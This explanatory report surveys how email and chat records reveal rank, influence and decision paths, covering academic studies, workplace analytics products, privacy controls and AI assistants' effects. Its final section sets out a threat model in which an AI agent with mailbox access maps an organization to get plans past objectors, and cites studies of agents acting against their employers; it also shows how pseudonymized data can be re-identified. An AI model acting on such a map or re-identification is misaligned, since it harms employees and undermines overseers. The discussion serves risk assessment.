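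The second organization was a Dutch child-care service with a much flatter hierarchy. In a single survey of 33 employees in one department, people who had frequent contact with many colleagues had a stronger reputation for power. Betweenness made no detectable difference. Labun argues that colleagues judge power from what they can see, and they notice that someone talks to everyone but not that someone lies on the shortest path between two other people. If that is right, counting contacts may predict a reputation for power better than a more sophisticated measure.

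In another department, Labun surveyed 44 employees three times and found that influence also shaped the network. Powerful people tended to befriend colleagues who regarded them as powerful, and employees who were skilled at using relationships strategically sought out powerful friends. Some of the links that appear to give a person influence may therefore exist because the person already had it.

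How much this matters depends on the purpose of the inference. An analyst who wants to identify people who are probably influential needs only a reliable correlation, whichever way the causation runs. Someone who wants to gain influence by making new contacts, or to reduce another person's influence by cutting them out of conversations, needs network position itself to affect influence. The recruiting studies support the first use much better than the second.

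### Following a decision through a thread

Even a reliable ranking of influential people wouldn't show who made a particular decision. An analyst would need to reconstruct the decision path to determine that.

A complete thread shows who wrote first, whom they addressed and copied, who joined later, who answered and how long each step took. It also shows who received the messages but did not reply.

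Suppose that E1, in the six-person office, wants to use a new supplier. E1 writes to M1 and copies E2. M1 forwards the message to the director, D, and copies the assistant, A. Forty minutes later A replies to M1, and M1 writes back to E1. Several quite different events would leave this record:

- D read the request, said yes across the desk, and A passed on the answer.
- A approved it under a standing rule, and D never read it.
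- A replied that D wanted to discuss it on Thursday, and M1 told E1 to go ahead anyway.

The decision was D's in the first case, A's in the second and M1's in the third. E2's silence is just as hard to interpret, because E2 may have agreed, left the message unread, or called M1 to object.

The people who could have blocked a decision may not appear in the email thread. If M1 knows that the finance department rejects any contract above $10,000, M1 may ask E1 to keep the price at $9,500. Finance never receives a message, although its rule affected the outcome more than most of the people who wrote did. In other cases, nobody makes a proposal because everyone expects the director to refuse it, so there is no thread to analyze.

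Reading the text would settle some of these questions. In the example, it would probably show what A told M1, but it might not show the real reasons for a decision. When Leers appointed Benson as joint head of the task force, he publicly cited time pressure and the group's broad assignment. His actual reason was that the members didn't trust Harris, which he kept quiet to avoid embarrassing Harris. Someone who read all the mail about the appointment might have found only the official explanation.

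An analyst can learn more from many similar decisions than from one. If 40 purchase requests all pass through A and none goes ahead until A replies, A's reply is probably a required step. Absences can help show who decides. If requests wait whenever D is on vacation but continue when A is away, A is probably relaying D's decisions. If they wait for A but not for D, A may well have authority over purchases. This works best for routine decisions that follow the same path each time. Unusual decisions, such as whether to close a division, offer few comparable cases and are more likely to involve private conversations.

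Investigators and courts later established a good deal about who did what at Enron, which might make the Enron archive a good place to test such methods, but most research on it has addressed other questions. *The network structures of corrupt innovations* found low reciprocity in covert networks, which may help to locate a secret project but doesn't identify who proposed or approved it. Bregolin inferred that superiors kept the right to decide, but this inference is about authority in general, and he didn't trace individual decisions.

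None of the studies described so far used email to reconstruct who made a set of real decisions and then checked the results against an independent record. Such a record would be easiest to find for routine decisions, because companies keep signed purchase orders, contracts and hiring approvals. But the person who signs a form may only be confirming what someone else decided, so a researcher would also need to interview the people involved, preferably before showing them what the email suggested.

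## Commercial network-analysis products and the limits on their data

The researchers in the earlier sections built their own networks, but a company can also buy a map of its working relationships. Vendors sell this mapping as organizational network analysis (ONA). Passive products build the map from email, calendar and chat logs that the company already keeps, while survey products use employees' answers about whom they rely on.

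### From logs to a report

Microsoft's passive product is now called Viva Insights. It covers email, meetings, and calls and chats in Teams, the company's chat and meeting software. It turns these records into a report in roughly four steps:

1. Collect the records. According to Microsoft's *Advanced insights FAQ*, the product starts with 13 months of data and adds more every week until it holds 27 months.
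2. Replace email addresses with coded identifiers, and attach details from the employer's personnel data, such as each person's level and department.
3. Find reciprocal interactions, in which each of two people has reached out to the other.
4. Calculate scores for people, pairs or groups, which an analyst can download or chart.

These are some of the scores, as Microsoft defines them:

| Score | Meaning |
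|---|---|
| Internal network size | Number of colleagues with whom the person had a reciprocal interaction that month |
| Strong ties | Contacts who are also connected to many of the person's other contacts |
| Diverse ties | Contacts who are connected to few of the person's other contacts |
| Influence score | How well connected the person is, based on how often they email, meet, call and chat with colleagues |
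| Influence rank | The person's place in the company by influence score, where 1 is the highest |
| Time with leadership | Hours spent with people two or more levels above on the organization chart |

The last score requires the organization chart, which the employer supplies, so Viva Insights doesn't have to infer the reporting tree that Josephs and colleagues struggled to rebuild. Its analysts use the communication data to learn what the chart doesn't show.

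Some of the scores are less precise than they look. Meeting hours include every meeting on a person's calendar, even those the person never joined. Customers can also change some of the rules used to calculate the scores, so the same score may mean different things at two companies.

The labels "strong" and "diverse" can also be misleading. Microsoft's *Collaboration between individuals (person-to-person)* explains that both kinds of tie involve frequent collaboration but differ in how many contacts the two people share. In the six-person office, manager M1 and engineer E1 exchange more mail than any other pair but share no other contacts. Their tie would presumably count as diverse, which Microsoft describes as typical of people who move in different circles, even though M1 is E1's boss. This is less likely in a larger team, where a manager and an employee would share several colleagues.

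### What Microsoft calls influence

Microsoft says a person with a high influence score has "greater potential to drive change." It defines influence rank as how well connected a person is to other well-connected people. The definition gives no formula, but this is the idea behind eigenvector centrality.

In the six-person office, eigenvector centrality weighted by message counts gives these results, with the highest score set to 1:

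| Person | Score |
|---|---|
| Assistant A | 1.00 |
| Manager M1 | 0.93 |
| Director D | 0.80 |
| Manager M2 | 0.72 |
| Engineer E1 | 0.59 |
| Engineer E2 | 0.44 |

The assistant comes first again, and the director comes third. If Microsoft's score works similarly, the assistant would rank as having the most potential to drive change, even if they only pass on messages.

Microsoft cites no test of the score against an independent measure of influence, and none of the studies described so far provides one. Research on similar measures gives mixed support. Labun found that people in frequent contact with many colleagues had a stronger reputation for power, but eigenvector centrality in email was a poor guide to people's positions in the Healthways survey. At Microsoft, most of the people with the highest PageRank scores in email managed nobody, though some may have been influential anyway.

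Microsoft's *Network Analysis*, a guide for customers' analysts, suggests using the data to identify informal leaders, key influencers and high-potential employees. It also advises checking the findings against qualitative feedback, which is sensible because feedback could reveal whether a central person changes anyone's mind. Microsoft says that Viva Insights isn't designed for evaluating, profiling or monitoring employees, but identifying high-potential employees seems to be a form of evaluation.

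### Employees who don't use email

Worklytics, an independent vendor of passive organizational network analysis, argues that email alone is no longer enough for this work. Its *Taking Network Analysis Beyond Email* presents six networks drawn from different tools at the same organization, each with a different set of relationships. The company says that up to 30% of employees in organizations it has analyzed may send no email for months at a time, and that senior managers use email heavily while most team members rely more on other tools.

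Worklytics has a reason to make these claims, since it sells software that combines data from many tools. It gives no sample size, and "as many as" presumably describes its most extreme case.

If the 30% figure is right for some companies, it would affect more than 30% of the pairs in their email networks. In a company of 1,000 people where 300 send no email, only the other 700 can have reciprocated email ties. They form 244,650 of the company's 499,500 pairs, so any method that requires mail in both directions would miss every relationship in the remaining 51%.

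Employees missing from the data could also make a method for inferring rank look better than it is. If the people who send no email are mostly junior, a program could place them below everyone else and usually be right. But that placement would be based only on their not using email, which doesn't show whom they work for.

Worklytics argues that working on the same document is a much stronger sign of collaboration than being on the same email thread. This argument is about relationships rather than influence. It seems right for two colleagues who revise a proposal together, but less so for 40 people who each fill in one row of a shared spreadsheet.

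Windmill also collects data passively, drawing on meetings, messages, code reviews, tasks and documents. It hides relationships weaker than a threshold it sets automatically. This keeps the map readable, but a customer who sees no link between two people can't tell whether they never work together or their relationship fell below the threshold.

Meetings are harder to analyze than mail because a calendar may not show that two meetings belong to the same project. *Collaboration Signatures* (2026) used one organization's meeting records to link meetings into sequences, and found that the sequences branched into separate lines of work more often than they merged. Each collaboration also had a distinctive pattern visible within its first few meetings. Such records could help an analyst follow a project that leaves little trace in email, but a split in the sequence wouldn't show who decided to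 divide the project.

### Asking employees instead

The Danish company Innovisor sells organizational network analysis (ONA) based on surveys. Its chief executive, Hansgaard, says in *Why Organizational Network Analysis is a MUST-KNOW Tool for Leaders* (2018) that ONA brings "hard evidence" to matters such as decision flows, knowledge sharing and informal influence, and removes gut feelings from decisions.

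Unlike a message log, a survey lets analysts ask employees directly about trust and influence, including employees who send no email.

But survey answers measure a person's reputation, and an analyst could mistake rank for informal influence if people name senior colleagues especially often, as they did at the childcare agency that Quintane and Kleinbaum studied. Employees who know that management will see the results may also avoid naming a colleague who organizes opposition.

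The claim about decision flows would need a stricter test. Researchers could ask employees about who normally chooses a new supplier, for example, then compare their answers with purchases where the decision-maker is known. No study described so far has done this for Innovisor's surveys or any other commercial product.

### Hidden names and small groups

Vendors also limit what their customers can see. Arkcoll of Worklytics says the company's product anonymizes and aggregates data and stores no message content. Microsoft documents its controls in detail, so they are easier to examine.

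The first control is a default setting that turns off Microsoft's behavioral reports, which include the network scores, for customers who joined after October 15, 2025. Microsoft also turned them off for earlier customers who had assigned no analyst since May 2025 or had never used the advanced analysis tools. An administrator can turn them on at any time.

Where the reports are on, Microsoft hides results for small groups. Microsoft's *Configure manager settings* describes two separate minimums, both of which must be at least five:

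- Minimum team size determines which managers can see reports about their teams. It counts the manager and the people below them, but only those with a Viva Insights service plan. A manager with ten employees, of whom three have a plan, has a team size of four and can't see the reports.
- Minimum group size hides results for any week in which too few people in a group were active in Outlook and Teams.

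A minimum group size of five makes it harder, but not always impossible, to learn about one person. Suppose six people average 20 hours of meetings a week, and five of them average 18. The totals are 120 and 90 hours, so the sixth person spent 30 hours in meetings. An analyst who could get both averages could work this out, unless the software blocked comparisons between overlapping groups.

The minimum group size applies to charts and group comparisons, but each row of a person-to-person report describes two individuals. Microsoft protects them by replacing their names with coded identifiers (pseudonymization). Analysts can still add columns for each person's job function, level and organization.

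Those details could identify many people, especially senior ones. A company with 10 job functions and 8 internal organizations would have 80 combinations of the two. If its 20 most senior people were spread among these at random, about four in five would be the only senior person in their combination. Anyone with a staff directory could then match their codes to names. Pseudonymization would protect an ordinary engineer with 50 similar colleagues much better than the executives whose connections are most worth knowing.

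Employers can also weaken the protection. According to a Microsoft employee posting as Jake_Caddes (2023) in *Viva Insights Privacy Policies*, Viva Insights contains no names by default, but analysts may see them if the employer includes them in the personnel data it uploads.

Other settings leave gaps in the data. Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings* describes how an employer can suppress subject lines containing sensitive words, hide data about people in certain email domains, and let employees opt out of reports that list individuals. Employees who opt out may well differ from those who don't. If those in a dispute with management opt out more often, an analyst would have the least data about the people most likely to resist a decision.

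### Italy's 21-day guideline

Laws and official guidance can limit the data available to analysts. Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, issued guidance on the metadata of employees' email in *Provvedimento del 6 giugno 2024* (2024). According to Confindustria's *Operational indications for the management of metadata of employees' e-mail accounts* (2024), this guidance replaced a December 2023 version that told employers to delete the metadata after seven to nine days. The authority changed the guidance after a public consultation.

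Italian employers can now keep the logs they need to run their email systems for up to 21 days. To keep them longer, employers must justify the special conditions that require it and follow the authorization procedures in the Workers' Statute, according to the employers' organization IOE. Freshfields' *Retention of Employee Metadata* (2025) reports that a later decision by the authority again called for short retention unless the employer has a suitable agreement with trade unions.

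Three weeks of company-wide logs would still reveal a good deal. Sims and colleagues mapped Los Alamos with 25 days of email, and two people who barely met the HP threshold of 30 messages in twelve weeks would exchange seven or eight in three. Occasional contacts would be missed most often. If a colleague writes to someone ten times a year at random times, there is only about a 44% chance that a given 21-day period would include any of those messages. An analyst also couldn't see whether a manager's contacts had changed in the months before the manager resigned.

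The limit applies to server logs, but not to every record of who wrote to whom. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, the guidance treats a message's technical headers as part of its "envelope," which remains available in the employee's mailbox. A single mailbox can still hold years of senders, recipients and dates, so the rule restricts mapping the whole company much more than mapping one person's ego network.

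How the guidance applies to products like Viva Insights is less clear. Microsoft says the product processes and stores its data in employees' mailboxes, but just because employees can look up information in their own mailboxes does not necessarily mean their employer may analyze it for everyone.

### How AI assistants change the network

Even a complete and legal record can go out of date if people change how they work, and AI assistants may be causing such a change. Rizzo (2026), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Collaboration and Social Networks*, studied more than 12,000 knowledge workers over 13 months while their organization introduced Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into its office software. The gradual rollout let Rizzo compare changes among workers who had Copilot with changes among those who didn't have it yet.

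Copilot increased the time people spent collaborating. Its users interacted with more colleagues, and their networks became less clustered, meaning their contacts were less likely to be connected to one another. They also did a larger share of their collaborating with colleagues they already had strong ties to.

An employee can gain contacts while also spending a larger share of their time with a few existing ones. Suppose an employee spends 20 hours a week working with 10 colleagues, including 12 hours with three long-standing partners. After getting Copilot, the employee spends 22 hours with 13 colleagues, including 15 hours with the same three. The number of contacts has risen by 30%, and the three partners' share of the time has risen from 60% to 68%.

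Rizzo concludes that AI may not displace contact between people, but other evidence is less reassuring, partly because it measures different things. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, a randomized trial with 6,000 workers by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, found that people who used an AI tool spent about three fewer hours a week on email, a reduction of 25%. This doesn't necessarily mean that they exchanged fewer messages or had weaker relationships, since they may have read and written faster. But a product that measures ties in hours would show a weaker tie between two people who spent less time on email, even if they exchanged as many messages as before.

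*Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) used activity records from several large international companies. Among people who used an AI system more than 100 times in 20 weeks, communication activity rose by 7.1% and work such as writing documents rose by 21.2%. They also spent less effort reading and organizing email. A network based on shared documents might therefore grow faster than one based on email, even if the underlying relationships stayed the same.

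*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) asked 248 knowledge workers to evaluate short descriptions of work situations. They were less inclined to seek help from colleagues when the work involved AI, especially for brainstorming. These were intentions in imagined situations, so they are weaker evidence than Rizzo's records of what people did. Still, both results could be right, because people might have more contact overall while asking each other for less advice. The volume of communication would then be a worse guide to the advice network.

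Rizzo's findings suggest that the strongest ties in a map built before an organization adopted AI may stay accurate longest, because people relied on those ties even more after adoption. The map is probably missing some new contacts among the weaker ties. The threshold that separated real relationships from incidental contact may also need adjusting. Microsoft distinguishes strong ties from diverse ones by the number of shared contacts, so a less clustered network could turn some strong ties into diverse ones even if the two people work as closely as before.

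Comparing people during a rollout is riskier still. If Copilot gives its users more contacts, those who get it first may rise in an influence ranking because of their software. Licensing can also change who appears in the data. Microsoft automatically gives anyone with a Copilot license a Viva Insights service plan. People with that plan count toward team size, so more managers may qualify to see reports as Copilot spreads.

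Microsoft's own calculations can change as well. In *Updates in computation of network metrics and cross-collaboration metrics in Viva Insights* (2024), Microsoft told customers to expect small changes in their results because the software had become better at detecting licensed employees' connections to unlicensed ones. An analyst who compared October with December that year could have seen a person's network grow even though only the counting method had changed.

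## What the text of messages adds

Cotterill argues in *Using Stylistic Features for Social Power Modeling* that people can infer only limited detail from metadata alone, and that message content is a richer source.

In the six-person office, message text could correct the ranking of assistant A above director D. If A writes to manager M1, "D is happy with the new supplier," the message in M1's mailbox is evidence that D makes the decision and A passes it on.

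Some evidence in the text is explicit, such as a job title in a signature or the organization charts that Agarwal and colleagues found attached to Enron emails. Other evidence comes from the purpose of a message, such as asking for approval, granting it or assigning a task. Tone can also help, because people often write more carefully to a boss.

Text can also reveal people who are missing from a thread. In *Have You Heard?*, Mitra and Gilbert (2012) searched 49,393 Enron messages for the names of people who weren't among the recipients, and found them in 7,206, or about 15%. They called these messages gossip, although their definition also covers ordinary business mail about a consultant. If M1 told an engineer about the finance department's limit on contracts, a reader would learn of a veto that the metadata missed.

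### Phrases that people send upward

Gilbert (2012) wanted to know whether the wording of a message reveals that it is going to a superior. He started with a ladder of Enron job titles, which Mitra and Gilbert reproduce:

| Level | Job titles |
|---|---|
| 6 | Chief executives and presidents |
| 5 | Vice presidents and directors |
| 4 | In-house lawyers |
| 3 | Managers |
| 2 | Traders |
| 1 | Specialists and analysts |
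| 0 | Employees |

Gilbert labeled a message "upward" only if every recipient outranked the sender, as Prabhakaran, Rambow and Diab explain in *Who's (Really) the Boss?* (2012). All other messages were "non-upward," including mail to peers and mail to a boss and a peer together. A director's message to a vice president was also non-upward, because the two shared a level.

He then used penalized logistic regression, which weights each phrase by how much it raises or lowers the estimated chance that a message is upward. The penalty shrinks the weights of phrases that add little to the prediction.

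*Email Language Tips Off Work Hierarchy* (2012), a press release from Gilbert's university, Georgia Tech, lists the strongest predictors. The top five for upward mail were "the ability to," "I took," "are available," "kitchen" and "thought you would." For downward mail they were "have you been," "you gave," "we are in," "title" and "need in." NPR's *Researcher Decodes Workplace Rank From Emails* (2012) adds "that we might" and "weekend" to the upward phrases.

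Some of these phrases make sense. "That we might" softens a suggestion, and "have you been" could begin a question about someone's progress. "Kitchen" is harder to explain and may reflect the habits of a few people. Gilbert's team removed phrases that seemed specific to Enron and discarded all mail sent after May 1, 2001, so that the remaining mail predated public knowledge of the company's troubles. These steps reduce the influence of Enron's particular circumstances, but only a test at another company could show whether the phrases work elsewhere.

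Gilbert put the probability that the pattern arose by chance at less than 1 in 1,000. This suggests the pattern is real, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because a phrase can be much more common in upward mail and still be missing from most messages. When Agarwal and colleagues used the phrases to pick the superior in a pair, the phrases did somewhat worse than a simple count of contacts.

Gilbert also suggested that the research could help map informal power, such as that of a chief executive's administrative assistant, who has a lot of influence but ranks low on the organization chart. But his labels came from job titles, so his program learned to recognize formal rank. If people wrote deferentially to the assistant, that deference would have counted as noise.

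### Telling upward mail from downward mail

Bramsen, Patel and colleagues (2011), in *Extracting Social Power Relationships from Natural Language*, combined everything each Enron employee had written to a particular colleague into one sample, then trained a program to decide whether the writer was addressing a superior or a subordinate. They used job titles to determine the correct answers. Short samples were harder to classify, so they used only the 142 with at least 500 words, about one in eight of the total.

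No author appeared in both the training and the test data. Otherwise, the program could have scored well by recognizing how particular people wrote.

The test set had about 57 cases, of which about 42 went upward. The published percentages imply these results:

| Method | Upward cases right | Downward cases right | Accuracy on the actual mix | Accuracy if both directions count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
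| Always guess "upward" | 42 of 42 | 0 of 15 | 74% | 50% |
| Single words and word pairs | 42 of 42 | 4 of 15 | 80.7% | 63.3% |
| Eight groups of phrases | 32 of 42 | 12 of 15 | 77.2% | 78.1% |

The program that used single words and word pairs looks best on the actual mix, but it labeled almost everything as upward. The last program was much better at recognizing mail from a boss. It used 106 phrases and grammatical patterns, grouped mainly by how strongly each was associated with upward or downward mail, and counted how often a writer used anything in each group. When Bramsen and colleagues gave the program the same 106 items separately, its balanced accuracy fell to 60.5%, probably because there were too few examples to learn a reliable weight for each item.

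The 78.1% is still a rough figure. There were only 15 downward cases, so one different answer would have changed it by more than 3 points.

Phrases typical of messages to superiors included "if you," as in "Let me know if you need anything." Those typical of messages to subordinates included "give me," as in "Read this over and give me a call." Bregolin found that higher-ranked Enron employees used broader language, particularly when providing information, which may be another cue to rank.

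The task became much harder when Bramsen and colleagues added mail between peers. In an early test with three possible answers, the program was right 44.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. An outsider would usually face this harder version of the task, as with the contact rule at Enron.

### Power within a single thread

A decision may take only three or four short messages, which together contain far fewer than 500 words. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore looked for power within single threads. They used 122 Enron threads containing 360 messages and had an annotator identify, for each thread, who had the authority to direct or approve someone else's actions in that situation.

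Who holds this kind of power can depend on the subject being discussed. In their example, a human resources employee has power over an office manager when enforcing a personnel policy, but the manager has the power when the two discuss office space for a new hire. A program that had learned only formal rank would make the same prediction in both cases.

One thread shows how much the order of messages matters. William sent Barry a file about gas inventories and wrote, "Let me know if you have any time to review." Twenty-six minutes later, Barry wrote to Stephanie, "Pls review and let's discuss asap." The annotator decided that William had power over Barry, and Barry over Stephanie.

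On its own, William's message could be a request from a peer or even a subordinate. Barry passed the work on quickly, which makes the message look more like an assignment. But Barry might also delegate a favor for a colleague, so the thread doesn't establish whether William outranks him.

Two more annotators, both students, read 47 of the threads, which had 289 participants in total. One thought that 19 people had situational power and the other thought 13 did, but they agreed on only 8. Their labels still matched for 94% of the participants, because most people in a thread obviously had no such power. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.472, where 1 is perfect agreement.

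Low agreement between annotators makes a program's score hard to interpret. If the second student's answers were treated as correct, the first student would have found 8 of the 13 powerful people and added 11 others. A program with the same score might be as good as a human reader, or it might be making quite different mistakes. The annotators were also outsiders, so their labels reflect a reader's impression of who had power rather than the employees' own understanding.

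Open displays of power were rare. Annotators marked 86 of 1,734 utterances, about 5%, as limiting how the other person could reasonably respond, in the way that "Please come to my office right now" does. Even these don't prove that the writer has power, since people sometimes give orders to try to gain it.

### Estimating who knows what

Language models might be able to work out from an argument about a server problem who understood it, which can't be done by counting phrases like "give me". Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, tested seven models on 27,188 Slack messages that 43 people at one company wrote over seven years.

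For each person, the model picked out technical terms and concepts from the messages and classified each as known, maybe known or unknown to that person. Watanabe and Ishimaru averaged these estimates across chat channels. Then 27 of the people rated their own knowledge of the same terms from 0 to 100, without seeing the model's estimates.

| Model | Mean error, in points | Median error, in points |
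|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.13 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.68 | 16.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.74 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.95 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5 | 32.70 | 28.5 |
| o3 | 32.71 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 33.38 | 30.0 |

The paper's best result, 21.13%, is the average gap between the model's estimate and the person's rating, not the share of terms the model got wrong. If the model estimated 80 and the person answered 60, the error was 20 points.

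It is hard to say whether 21 points is good, because Watanabe and Ishimaru compared the models only with one another. If people's ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a program that always answered 50 would have a mean error of 25 points, which is lower than that of five of the seven models. If the ratings clustered around one value, a constant guess near that value would have an even lower error.

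Self-ratings are also weak ground truth. Two people with the same skill may rate themselves differently, and people may know a lot about subjects that never come up in chat. Participants rated only terms the models had extracted, so the evaluation didn't penalize a model for missing someone's main area of expertise. A stricter test would be to ask colleagues whom they go to for help with each subject, or to give people a problem to solve.

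Errors were relatively large for people with very few messages, but beyond that, more messages did not reliably improve the estimates, even for people with ten times as many. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that much of the chat was small talk, coordination and brief acknowledgments.

All seven models were available by October 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Newer models might do better, but in this test GPT-5 was barely more accurate than the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly worse than the lighter Flash. Part of the error probably comes from the chat logs and self-ratings, which a better model can't fix.

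### Asking employees for the missing pieces

When the messages don't contain an answer, an AI agent could ask someone. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, tested this in 864 simulations of invented companies with 20, 75 or 200 employees.

In each simulation, one employee knew everything about a data table, and pieces of that knowledge had spread to colleagues through formal and informal ties. The agent knew the formal hierarchy but not the informal ties. It started with someone at the bottom of the hierarchy, asked questions, updated its description of the table and scored its own work. If an employee mentioned a colleague who might know more, the agent questioned that colleague next.

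The agent's final description mentioned every column of the table in 820 simulations (94.9%). Zuin and colleagues call this "full-knowledge recall," but that term overstates the result. The agent knew the column names from the start, so it could have mentioned them all without learning what any of them meant.

Other measures were mixed. In a second AI evaluation, the column descriptions averaged 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original but only 2.65 for coherence. The agent rated its own work 7.43 out of 10 on average, and 6.75 when it could see the correct description.

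The simulations are more useful for showing how a company's size and informal ties affect the search. The agent made about 9 contacts on average in companies of 20 employees and about 36 in companies of 200, counting repeat visits. In the largest companies, it reached the one fully informed employee only 14% of the time, so it usually relied on partial information from others. It needed about 36 contacts on average when there were no informal ties, compared with 15 when there were many.

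These numbers depend on the rules Zuin and colleagues chose for how knowledge spreads. The same model, GPT-4o mini, played both the agent and the employees. Each simulated employee had a written description of what they knew and some of what their contacts knew, and presumably had no reason to hide it. A real employee may forget, guess, be too busy to answer or wonder why an AI system is asking. Zuin and colleagues have begun a trial with real employees at Kunumi, the company where they work, and report early signs of better documentation.

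### Missing tests of rank and influence

Identifying who understands a database does not establish who can stop a project. A search for newer research found no study that scored a language model's inferences about rank, influence or decision rights from a real organization's messages.

The closest example was a demonstration in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), in which a language model read one Enron employee's mail, concluded that he was an options trader and described his main personal relationships. This shows that a model can turn a single mailbox into a readable account of someone's life, but not how often such accounts are right. The Enron archive is also public, so the model may have learned about some of the people in it during training.

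A proper test would use private email from a company whose organization chart the researchers could check. They could run the test once with the original messages and again after removing signatures, job titles and attached charts. The first result would show how much a reader with full access could find out, and the second would show how much the model could infer from behavior. For both, they should report how well a simple contact count performs on the same pairs.

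Current models can follow requests and replies in a way that Gilbert's and Bramsen's programs could not, so I expect them to be more accurate than those programs were in 2011 and 2012. The size of the improvement is unknown, especially for influence, where people may disagree on the right answer.

### When AI writes the messages

AI may also remove some of the evidence. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu et al., 2026) compared more than 600 emails written by people and language models. The writers played a human resources officer at a fictional company and handled tasks such as refusing a new employee's request for a private office. Another model rated each email's empathy and formality from 1 to 7.

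The models' emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's emails varied much more. When models rewrote the human emails, the emails became more formal and empathetic too. One model, Qwen 3 30B, failed to produce emails low in both qualities when prompted to, unless it also had human examples to copy.

People may have good reason to accept a model's rewrites of their emails. GPT-4o judged whether each email achieved its goal, and it passed 23.5% of the human emails and about half of those from the best models. In most cases, a model's rewrite of a human email did better than the original.

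Writing assistants could remove some of the cues that earlier programs used. Bramsen and colleagues cite Morand (2000), who found that people perceive emails from subordinates to superiors as more polite. If an assistant makes everyone polite, that difference should shrink. This is an inference, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether readers could guess rank from the emails, and all the writers played the same role.

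An invented example shows how the loss could happen. Suppose "if you have any questions" appears in 6% of upward messages and 2% of downward ones, so it is three times as common in upward mail. An assistant then rewrites half of all messages and puts the phrase in 20% of them, whoever the recipient is. The rates become

upward: 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 20% = 13%

downward: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

The phrase is now only about 1.2 times as common in upward mail, so it is a very weak indicator of rank. If the assistant had deleted the phrase from the messages it rewrote, the rates would have been 3% and 1%, and the phrase would have been rarer but just as informative when it appeared.

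The opposite could also happen. An employee who tells the assistant that a message is for the boss may get a more deferential draft than they would have written. And if junior staff use assistants more than executives do, polished emails could come to indicate lower rank than curt ones with typos.

Rewriting messages with an assistant should do less damage to evidence of what people do than to evidence of how they phrase things. If an assistant turns "give me the numbers by Friday" into a paragraph of thanks, the message still has to include the request and the deadline. A model that identifies requests, approvals and deadlines should therefore lose less information than a program that counts phrases.

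## What an AI agent with mailbox access could learn and use

An AI agent that reads workplace email might learn enough about an organization to get a plan past the people who would object to it. The argument for taking this possibility seriously has five premises:

1. The agent sees enough of the organization's messages.
2. It can turn them into an accurate map of who works with whom and who reports to whom.
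3. The map shows who has influence and who can approve or block a decision, as well as who ranks above whom.
4. The map stays accurate as people change jobs and contacts.
5. Plans that use the map succeed more often than plans that don't.

Researchers have mostly defended or questioned parts of this argument. Miao and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*. They argue that attackers with language models can use message history and network structure to find believable ways to approach a target. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about agents that companies deploy themselves. In their simulated workplaces, agents read messages and files and sometimes acted against the people they worked for.

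Some doubts concern whether an agent would misuse what it reads. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that better training brought such behavior close to zero on Anthropic's original tests. Other doubts concern whether the records reveal enough. Jacobs thought earlier findings from single companies were overstated, and Quintane and Kleinbaum recommended surveys for studying influence. They weren't writing about AI, but an agent relying on metadata would face the same gaps.

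### One mailbox or the whole organization

Personal agents such as OpenClaw generally work for one user and see that user's mail. In a company of 1,000 people, one mailbox can directly show at most 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs of employees, or 0.2%. Copied and forwarded messages reveal some of the others.

How much an agent learns also depends on whose mailbox it can read. In the six-person office, engineer E2's mailbox would hold 55 of the 245 messages and none to or from the director. The assistant's mailbox would hold 105, including every message the assistant exchanged with the director and both managers.

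Coverage grows quickly if agents can pool what they read in several mailboxes. A message between two people is visible if either of them has connected an account, so if a share s of employees do so at random, the share of pairs an agent can observe is

1 − (1 − s)².

With 10% of employees connected, this is 19%; with 30%, it is 51%; and with half, it is 75%. Unless the company keeps each user's data separate, a popular assistant could gain nearly organization-wide access without any administrator granting it.

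A single mailbox also has advantages over a company-wide log. It contains message text, attachments and often years of history, so an agent could probably identify its user's boss from a few messages. If a plan needs only that boss's approval, the agent may not need data on the other 499,000 pairs.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Layered Ego Networks in Email Communication*, tested how well a mailbox separates its owner's close contacts from looser ones. They used a model associated with the researcher Robin Dunbar, in which people's relationships form layers:

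| Layer | People, counting the layers inside it | Minimum contact |
|---|---|---|
| Support clique | 5 | Weekly |
| Sympathy group | 15 | Monthly |
| Affinity group | 50 | Every six months |
| Active network | 150 | Yearly |

Researchers counted the messages each Enron mailbox owner sent to each contact in a year, then used a program to group contacts with similar counts into layers. The most common result in 2001 was five layers, found in 30 of the 156 active owners. Among these owners, layers of about 5, 15 and 50 people appeared, along with an inner group of about 3. The expected layer of 150 did not appear, perhaps because work email leaves out much of a person's social life.

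The method failed on the archive of one very active public figure, whose mail became public through a legal investigation. This person averaged about 22 messages a day, compared with about 1 for the Enron owners. The program split the closest contacts into tiny groups and put most of the others into one large outer layer. Dunbar's thresholds failed too, because this person had weekly contact with many people, which placed them in the inner layers.

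Di Cursi and colleagues fixed this by multiplying every contact threshold by 17. They based that number on the person's fifth most frequent contact, to whom the person wrote roughly 900 messages a year. Clearer layers then appeared. In the last three years of the data, the contacts who received more mail also sent more, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.95.

This is decent evidence that the relationships ran in both directions, but weaker evidence that the layers reflect closeness, because a busy assistant would pass the same test. The rescaling also assumes that about five people belong in the innermost layer, so it can't confirm that number. An agent that applied one fixed threshold to everyone would probably do worst on very busy mailboxes, some of which probably belong to senior executives.

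### Whether the map would be accurate

An agent with access to the whole organization's mail would have far less missing data but would still need to interpret the mail. At Microsoft, even the best method for rebuilding the reporting tree did better near the top than at lower levels. Many agents could avoid having to infer the tree by opening the organization chart or a staff directory.

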